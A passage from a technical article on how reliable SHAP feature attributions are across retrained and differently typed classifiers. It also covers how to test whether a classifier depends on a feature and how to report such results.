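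Their remedy is to train many models and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP over them. They call the method DASH and recommend at least 25 models. Suppose the attributions of two features differ by Δ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ from model to model. The average over M independent models then ranks the pair in the wrong order with a probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

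where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Limiting this probability to 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. If Δ is zero, the probability stays at 50% however many models one trains, so the honest report is a tie.

The two correlated tumour features show how slowly averaging can work. Their flip rate was 45% for both single models and averages of 10, and 30% for averages of 25. It was zero for averages of 50, but only because there were just 50 models, so every such average was the same. The gap between these features is about 0.15σ, so by the formula about 120 models are needed, and independent averages of 50 would get the order wrong 14% of the time. Caraker and colleagues concluded from the 50 models that the features have a true order, but it would be safer to call them tied.

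To identify ties, they divide the average difference by its standard error and treat a result below 1.96 as a tie. A higher result means that the averages probably differ, which is no guarantee for single models. With 25 models, a result of exactly 1.96 corresponds to a gap of 0.39σ, and about 35% of single models would still rank the pair the other way round. (The preprint's figure of roughly 2.5% confuses the reliability of the average with that of one model.)

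The average describes the ensemble, which may differ considerably from the classifier in use. Suppose a company runs the sender-only filter, and retraining would produce sender-only and domain-only filters equally often. The average is then 0.91 for each feature, which fairly summarizes what training tends to produce, but the company's filter ignores the domain. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging doesn't change the deployed model, and for debugging they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values next to the average.

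Their advice that lenders explain refusals with the averaged ranking is harder to defend. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Averaging gives each applicant a single answer, but only one model made the decision, and the top feature in the averaged ranking may be one that this model doesn't use.

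A lender that wants more stable reasons could deploy the ensemble itself. If the deployed score is the average of 25 models' scores, its interventional SHAP values are exactly the averages of the models' signed SHAP values, because the calculation is linear in the scores. The same is not true of mean absolute SHAP values. If half of the models raise the score for late-night emails and the other half lower it by the same amount, the time of day has a large average importance even though the combined score ignores it.

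### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Changing the type of model usually alters a ranking more than retraining does. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three seeds each. For each test case that all five models put in the same class (68% of cases on average), the study compared the SHAP values of every pair of models. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The mean correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

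Thackshanaramana calls these models "prediction-equivalent", but they match only in the class they choose, while SHAP normally explains the score. Two phishing filters that block emails with a score of 1 or more illustrate the difference:

| Email | Score −1 + a + 2ab | Score −2 + 1.5a + 2.5b | Decision of both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender, no link | −1 | −2 | Deliver |
| Known sender, link | −1 | 0.5 | Deliver |
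| Unknown sender, no link | 0 | −0.5 | Deliver |
| Unknown sender, link | 2 | 2 | Block |

The filters make the same decision for every email. They also give the last email the same score and have the same base value of 0. Yet SHAP gives the sender 1.25 and the link 0.75 for the first filter, and the reverse for the second. Both explanations are correct, because the filters score the other three kinds of email differently.

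The disagreements in the study are therefore consistent with the rule that classifiers with identical scores have identical interventional SHAP values. The models may even have predicted different classes for some cases, since the analysis left out any cases where they did.

Part of the gap may also come from the study's use of TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. With LIME on five of the datasets, the difference between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using the same method for all the models could also have contributed.

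The disagreements affect the features people look at. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two sets of top three features differed by at least one feature, although only 8% of the pairs had none in common. On US census data, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex among the top features would find it only for logistic regression. But XGBoost had much of the same information, because the relationship column records who is a husband or a wife.

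### The within-type correlation of 1.000

Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on 20 datasets, using the same training and test rows for every model, to separate the effects of model type from those of chance in training. The SHAP rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369. The rankings from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which Thackshanaramana treats as the main evidence that model type causes the disagreement.

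The study's models had default settings, however, and with those XGBoost makes no random choices. The 1.000 therefore compares a model with a copy of itself, just as the 50 identical XGBoost rankings on the tumour data did. A separate experiment in the study gives a more useful picture, because it compares models that really differ:

| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
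| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Models of the same type agree more on average, but two neural networks agree hardly more than a tree ensemble and a linear model.

### The theorem on interactions

Thackshanaramana also states a theorem that if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree models agree with each other more than they agree with linear models, and collecting more data doesn't eliminate the gap. The argument is that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model depends only on that feature's own value, whereas in a tree model it can also depend on other features. With enough data, tree models approach the same function, so their SHAP values converge. A linear model can't represent that function, so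 its SHAP values stay different.

The idea is plausible, but the proof switches between classes and scores. The step showing that two tree models converge assumes only that they predict the same classes, so it would also apply to a tree and a linear model, and the gap would disappear. That conclusion would be right when SHAP explains the final decision. The two phishing filters in the table make the same decisions, so both features get 0.375 with either filter. But when SHAP explains the score, predicting the same classes isn't enough to make even two trees agree.

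The theorem's main exception, that the gap is zero if the true relationship is a sum of single-feature effects, is also wrong. A U-shaped effect of one feature meets that condition, but a tree can learn it and a linear model can't. Conversely, an interaction need not change any ranking. For yes/no features, the score 10a + b + 0.1ab and its closest linear approximation rank the two features in the same order for all four kinds of email, because a's effect is so much larger than b's.

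### Hiring models at three firms

Classifiers can also differ because they were trained on different outcomes. In *Learning about Markets from Models*, Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026) studied a Mexican hiring platform whose clients include a consumer goods firm, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer. Applicants to all three answer the same 42 questions, which measure seven traits such as diligence and collaboration. For each firm, they trained a random forest to predict whether a new worker would stay for more than 90 days. They had no access to the platform's deployed models, so their results describe their own reconstructions of those models.

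Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each forest ranked the one who stayed higher in 86–91% of pairs at its own firm, but in only 47–51% at the other firms, which is about chance. Each forest therefore predicts who stays only at its own firm, whereas the retraining studies compared equally accurate models of one outcome.

Alidaee and colleagues applied all three forests to the same 172,242 later applications and computed SHAP values, treating each trait as one group of features. They measured agreement between firms within each of five bands of overall test score and averaged the results. The correlation between the firms' rankings of the seven traits by mean absolute SHAP was 0.293. The correlation between signed SHAP values for individual applications, compared trait by trait, was −0.067, so whether a trait counted for or against an applicant at one firm gave almost no information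 about its direction at another.

Even 0.293 is weak evidence of agreement, because if the three firms' rankings of the seven traits were random, the average of their three pairwise correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.24. The traits were also close in importance. At the consumer goods firm, emotional control ranked first with a mean absolute SHAP of 3.76 percentage points, and collaboration had 3.65, so a small change in the model could reverse their order.

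The low signed agreement is less surprising given that the scores of any two firms' models had rank correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. Training noise explains only part of this. Forests trained on separate halves of one firm's data had score correlations of 0.38 to 0.45. When the researchers shuffled the firm labels and retrained the forests 500 times, the average correlation between models was 0.26 and was never as low as with the real labels.

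A separate analysis suggests that the direction of some relationships differs between firms. In the middle of the range, the change in retention associated with a higher emotional-control score was 8 to 10 percentage points lower at the coffee chain than at the clothing retailer. Collaboration had the largest mean absolute SHAP averaged over the firms, but the same analysis found no clear difference between firms in how collaboration relates to retention.

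The forests' high accuracy may overstate how much they learned about why workers stay. Logistic regression ranked only 53–58% of pairs correctly at the same firms, and the accuracy tests split the data by application rather than by person. If some people applied more than once and gave similar answers, a forest could predict their outcomes by matching their applications.

### Conditions that favour agreement

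Rankings are more likely to agree when features are weakly correlated, because one feature can't easily replace another and a model that leaves out a useful feature loses accuracy. Strong correlation doesn't always make a ranking unstable, though. In the tumour data, "mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%. Caraker and colleagues also found no unstable pairs in loan data from Lending Club. Three pairs of features were correlated, but their rankings were stable because the features in each pair differed clearly in importance.

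They measured the effect of such gaps on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, dividing each gap by its standard deviation across retrained models:

| Gap in standard deviations | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 23% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 15% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 5% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 0.3% |
| More than 3 | 0% |

Two features at least two standard deviations apart will thus probably keep their order after retraining. The gaps and flip rates come from the same attributions, so the order may flip slightly more often in new models than in the table.

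Tree and linear models are more likely to agree when there are few interactions between features and each feature's individual effect is close to linear. There is little empirical evidence for this. Thackshanaramana reports that 12% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5 on a dataset with four features, compared with 61% on a text dataset with 856, and attributes the difference to interactions. But when hundreds of words have almost no effect, their order in the ranking is mostly random, which lowers the correlation with or without interactions.

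SHAP rankings agree most across similar model types when training also divides weight between correlated features in the same way. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, always gives two identical columns equal weights, so they tie in the ranking. With a lasso, as in the gene experiment, slightly different data can change which of the two the model keeps.

When correlated features make the ranking unstable, grouping them can restore agreement. If the unknown sender and the new domain form one group, the group's mean absolute SHAP value is 1.82 for both the sender-only and the domain-only classifiers, and 1.98 for the classifier that uses both columns.

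## Testing whether a classifier depends on a feature, and reporting the result

A SHAP ranking that stays the same across many retrained classifiers does not show whether any one of them depends on a particular feature. Someone who sees a long SHAP bar for links therefore needs a separate test before writing "the classifier uses links", and the right test depends on what they mean by "uses".

| Claim | Test | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show |
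|---|---|---|---|
| The score depends on links (functional dependence) | Add or remove links in real emails and run the same classifier again | Changing the link changes the score of those emails | Whether links make the classifier more accurate |
| Links help to predict phishing (contribution to accuracy) | Train with and without the link column and compare the errors on new emails | The training program predicts better with the column | Whether the classifier now in use depends on it |
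| A certain part of the program responds to links (mechanism) | Change that part's output while the program runs | The score depends on that part for those emails | What the part computes, or whether another part could replace it |

### Changing the feature in real rows

The SHAP values alone can't settle functional dependence in general, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows. Running the classifier on changed rows can:

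1. Draw rows at random from the emails that the claim is about.
2. Change the feature to other values that it takes in the data, together with any column that has to change with it.
3. Run the same classifier again and record the change in score for every row.
4. Report the share of rows whose score changed, the average absolute change and the largest change.

Suppose an analyst switches the link feature in equal numbers of the four kinds of email in the phishing example. The score changes by 2 in half of the emails and stays the same in the rest, so the average absolute change is 1. The signed average is 0 because adding a link raises the score as often as removing one lowers it.

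If the classifier has no random component, a single score that changes when only the feature is edited proves that the classifier depends on that feature. If the edit changes none of the scores for 300 randomly drawn emails, the classifier may still depend on the feature, but one can be 95% confident that the same edit would affect fewer than 1% of such emails. Reading the program can sometimes rule out dependence completely. For example, if no tree in an ensemble tests a column, the score can't depend on that column.

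The changed rows should also be ones that could occur in practice. At the company described earlier, the mail server strips links from all mail from unknown senders. Adding or removing a link leaves every email from a known sender at −1. Adding a link to an email from an unknown sender raises its score from 0 to 2, but nobody at the company receives such an email. The function therefore depends on links, even though no realistic edit changes a score. A careful analyst would report both facts, because links would affect scores if the server stopped stripping them.

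Redundant columns can make a test miss a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier adds 2 units to the score of an email from an unknown sender if either "contains a link" or "number of links above zero" equals 1. If the email has a link, setting one of these columns to 0 doesn't change the score, but setting both to 0 removes the 2 units. The safest approach is to edit the email itself and let the usual software recompute every column.

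If the original emails are unavailable, explicit rules can catch some impossible rows. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a version of KernelSHAP that repairs each filled-in record until it passes a set of checks before running the detector on it. The same repair could be applied before a direct test. But a record that passes the checks may still be very rare. A repair can also alter other features, and then the change in score is no longer due to one feature alone.

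The result also depends on how much the test changes the feature. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on artificial data with three features that range from 0 to 1. They defined a feature's true importance as the drop in the network's output when the feature falls by 0.01. The plain gradient's attributions scored 0.980 for similarity to these true importances, and KernelSHAP's scored 0.601, where the maximum is 1.

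This doesn't show that the KernelSHAP values were wrong, because a step of 0.01 measures a slope, while KernelSHAP compared each feature with a value of zero. The labeling rule contains the term 0.5 sin(πx/2), which is flat at x = 1. The term is 0.5 higher there than at zero, but lowering x by 0.01 changes it by only 0.00006. Someone who reports a direct test should therefore state how far the feature moved.

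### Removing the feature and retraining

Whether a feature contributes to accuracy depends on the data and training as well as on the classifier. In the earlier example, the two signs, an unknown sender and a newly registered domain, agree in 90% of emails, and the classifier uses only the sender.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sender-only classifier, unchanged data | 86% | 0.405 |
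| Same classifier, sender values shuffled among emails | 50% | 1.058 |
| New classifier, trained without the sender column | 86% | 0.405 |

Shuffling the sender column lowers the fixed classifier's accuracy to that of guessing, so its accuracy depends entirely on that column. Retraining without the column doesn't lower accuracy, because the new classifier uses the domain instead. An engineer can use the second row to predict what happens if the sender column breaks, and a manager can use the third to decide whether to keep paying for the sender data.

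The choice of loss can also change the conclusion. A classifier trained on both columns has a log loss of 0.362. Retraining it without the domain column raises the log loss to 0.405 but leaves accuracy at 86%, so the domain improves the predicted probabilities but not the decisions.

Retraining adds its own random variation. To measure it, one can train several models on each set of columns, using the same seeds and tuning procedure for both, and compare the difference in performance between the sets with the spread within each. A difference smaller than that spread is weak evidence that the feature helps.

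Researchers also use retraining to test a whole ranking of features. In the remove-and-retrain method (ROAR) that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers hide the top-ranked features, train a new model and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after hiding random features. If hiding the top-ranked features reduces accuracy more, that supports the ranking. The new model is trained on data without the hidden features, so the method avoids testing the original model on inputs unlike its training data.

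Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a correct ranking can fail this test. In the table, SHAP correctly ranks the sender first for the sender-only classifier, but hiding the sender and retraining leaves accuracy at 86%. Under ROAR, this would count against the ranking even though it is correct.

### Intervening on the internals

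Testing a claim about mechanism requires changing something inside the classifier, as in the activation patching described earlier. A control makes the result more convincing. If copying a hidden unit's value from an email without a link lowers the score, a suitable control is to copy the value from an email that has a link but a different greeting. If both copies lower the score equally, the unit may respond to something other than links.

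SHAP values for a model's internal features cannot replace such an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests them on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers used 100 pairs of texts with a known edit and checked whether SHAP gave larger values to the features affected by the edit than to randomly chosen ones. It did so in about 79% of comparisons when the edit inserted text, but in only 52% when the edit removed text. Guessing would give 50%. SHAP may therefore help find candidate features after an insertion, but researchers would still have to change those features to confirm their effect.

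### Deletion tests

A deletion test starts with one input and replaces its features in order of their attributions, largest first. A steep fall in the classifier's score counts as a sign of a good ranking. An insertion test starts with a reference input and adds the original input's features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the score rise quickly.

The results of both tests depend on the replacement values, and replacing one feature at a time can create off-distribution inputs. For example, the classifier with the score −1 + a + 2ab + 10(a − c), where column c copies the sender column a, gives an email with all three features a score of 2. Replacing a with 0 and leaving c at 1 lowers the score to −11, although real emails, where a = c, never score below −1. Replacing both a and c with 0 lowers it only to −1.

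The test result therefore agrees with the interventional SHAP value of 6.25 for a, but both numbers come from the same kind of impossible email, so their agreement is little evidence about real emails. Sarpong and Commey report earlier work in which a model's poor behaviour on off-distribution inputs could entirely explain an attribution's apparent success in such tests.

Interactions between features distort deletion tests even when every input is realistic. Suppose a score is high whenever at least one of two features is present. If an input has both, deleting one leaves the score unchanged, so the feature deleted first looks useless, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Deleting features in groups as well as one at a time can reveal their joint effect.

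Because of these problems, deletion tests are better for comparing feature rankings for one classifier than for proving that a ranking is right. The comparison should use the same rows and realistic replacements for every ranking, and include a random ranking. It should also use a second metric, because Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that one metric often ranks a method highest when another ranks it lowest.

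### Planted features

A planted-feature test checks an explanation method on a classifier that has to use a known signal. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark of this kind and found that some methods were more likely than others to rate unimportant features as important. But a classifier doesn't have to use an added signal just because it correlates with the label. Zhou and colleagues note that a model trained to recognise backgrounds can ignore a foreground object, even if the object also predicts the label.

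Their solution is to weaken all the other signals first. With two classes, the procedure is:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Without a new signal, no classifier's expected accuracy can then exceed the larger of r and 1 − r.
2. Add a signal that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every picture in one class.
3. Train a classifier and check that its accuracy on new data is clearly above the limit. If so, it must use the signal.

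With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%. On 200 test cases, a classifier that doesn't use the signal has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60%.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random and trained 100 networks, each with one of five signals: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five explanation methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution inside the regions where the signal could appear. A random map would have put 40% there, because those regions covered that share of the picture.

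The result is a serious warning for anyone who uses SHAP to search for unwanted signals, but not all of the missing 31% is error. High accuracy shows that the rest of the image rarely changes the predicted class. It can still change the score slightly, and the pixels that do so should receive some attribution.

The methods often revealed a watermark more easily when its presence was the clue than when its absence was. This resembles the gap between inserted and removed text in the test of internal features. SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, which people are more likely to notice without it.

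Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. For a phishing filter that reads the text of emails, an analyst could assign random labels to a copy of the training emails and add a harmless footer to those now labelled phishing. The analyst would then train the usual type of classifier on this copy and compute SHAP values with the planned settings. If the footer doesn't rank first, the analyst should review the settings. If it does, SHAP can detect an obvious signal with those settings, though perhaps not a subtle one.

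In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set each network's weights by hand, so there is no doubt about what it computes. Their tests include weighted sums, interacting features and logical rules. For a network that computes a logical AND, KernelSHAP had a mean squared error of 0.355, compared with 0.010 for permutation sampling.

Lee and colleagues measure error against the effect of replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so even exact SHAP values could count as wrong. The gap between the two methods is still informative, because both estimate the same values if they use the same reference. Lee and colleagues blame KernelSHAP's poor results on nonlinear networks on its linear model. But with enough coalitions, its regression returns exact SHAP values for any classifier, so a more likely cause is that too few coalitions were sampled.

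They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that did this most reliably, permutation sampling assigned 67% of the attribution to the trigger, KernelSHAP assigned 14%, and deleting one word at a time assigned 100%. If nothing except the trigger affected the response, exact SHAP values would also assign it 100%. The shortfall must therefore come from estimation error or from the model's reaction to prompts with missing words.

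Another of their tests exposed an error in a widely used package's implementation of DeepLIFT, the method Deep SHAP builds on. Artificial tests are good for finding such errors because they don't have to resemble real data to do so. *xaitimesynth* (2026) presents software that adds a short signal to each time series and records its position. Explanations can be fairly judged against that position only if the trained classifier relies on the signal.

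### How people read attributions

Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people used explanations to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series. The explanations resembled feature attributions and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.

Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy by a similar amount. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. The results show that better attributions don't necessarily lead to better understanding, but they don't show how often people misread SHAP plots, because the researchers built their own explanations instead of using those plots.

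*CoAX* (2026) describes a similar task with 335 participants, who saw importance scores, attributions or no explanation. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of those recruited, after a simple comprehension check. The results therefore describe people who can already read the display, and readers of a company report may do worse.

People can also like an explanation without understanding the model. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a study in which ten novices and ten experts used KernelSHAP and two other kinds of explanation. It measured usability and satisfaction, neither of which shows whether someone understood the model. The design in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* is more useful here because it compares people's accuracy, confidence and time with several Shapley variants and with no explanation, so it can reveal explanations that make people more confident without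 improving their decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a survey of user studies found often inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

To test whether readers understand a waterfall plot, a researcher could show them the phishing email's plot, with a score of 2 and a bar of 0.75 for the link, and ask what the score would be without the link. The best answer is "I can't tell", because the plot doesn't contain enough information to work out that score. Anyone who answers 1.25 has mistaken the bar for the effect of removing the link.

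### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They present it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Type of model, training data, and whether the values explain log-odds, probability, a decision or loss |
| Features | What counts as one feature, how columns are grouped, and any change made to the values for display |
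| Background | Which rows, and how many |
| Value function | Interventional, conditional or another rule |
| Coalitions | The estimator and how it chooses coalitions |
| Axioms | Which guarantees hold for this method and which do not |
| Approximation | Number of samples, seeds and variation between runs |
| Sanity check | Whether the attributions change after randomising the model's weights or training on shuffled labels |
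| Evaluation | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| Known problems | Weaknesses that apply to this case, such as correlated features |

The sanity check is easy to pass with SHAP. Exact interventional or conditional SHAP values depend only on the classifier's scores, so they normally change when randomizing the weights changes the scores. A failure would suggest a software error, but a pass is little evidence that readers can trust the explanation.

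Infidelity, a suggested measure of faithfulness, needs care with SHAP values because it treats attributions as slopes. It multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and compares the sum with the actual change in score. In the earlier linear example, each recipient adds 0.1 to the score and the average is 30 recipients, so an email with 35 has a SHAP value of 0.5 for recipient count. Removing one recipient lowers the score by 0.1, but the formula gives a drop of 0.5. For a linear model, first dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average would fix this.

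Sarpong and Commey claim no sampling error for their own example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP and 1,000 background rows. That is true only for those 1,000 rows, not for any larger population they represent. A report should also give the number of background rows the software used, which can be smaller than the number supplied.

The checklist has no item for the number of models. A report about one deployed classifier should say so, and a report about what training tends to produce should give the number of models, what varied between them and how often the ranking changed. It should also list strong correlations between features, and state the exact claim next to the test that supports it. For the phishing classifier, a short report could read:

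> We explained the log-odds of phishing for an email with a link from an unknown sender. Its score is 2 and the base value is 0. The background is all email, where the four combinations of sender and link are equally common and the two features are uncorrelated. We used interventional SHAP with each column as a separate feature and evaluated all four coalitions, so the values are exact and don't depend on a seed. The SHAP values are 1.25 for the unknown sender and 0.75 for the link. We then switched the link feature in all four kinds of email and reran the same classifier. The score changed by 2 for emails from unknown senders and by 0 for emails from known senders. We conclude that this classifier's score depends on links when the sender is unknown. We tested only this classifier and did not retrain it without the link column or inspect its program, so we don't claim to know whether links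 improve its accuracy or how it computes the score.
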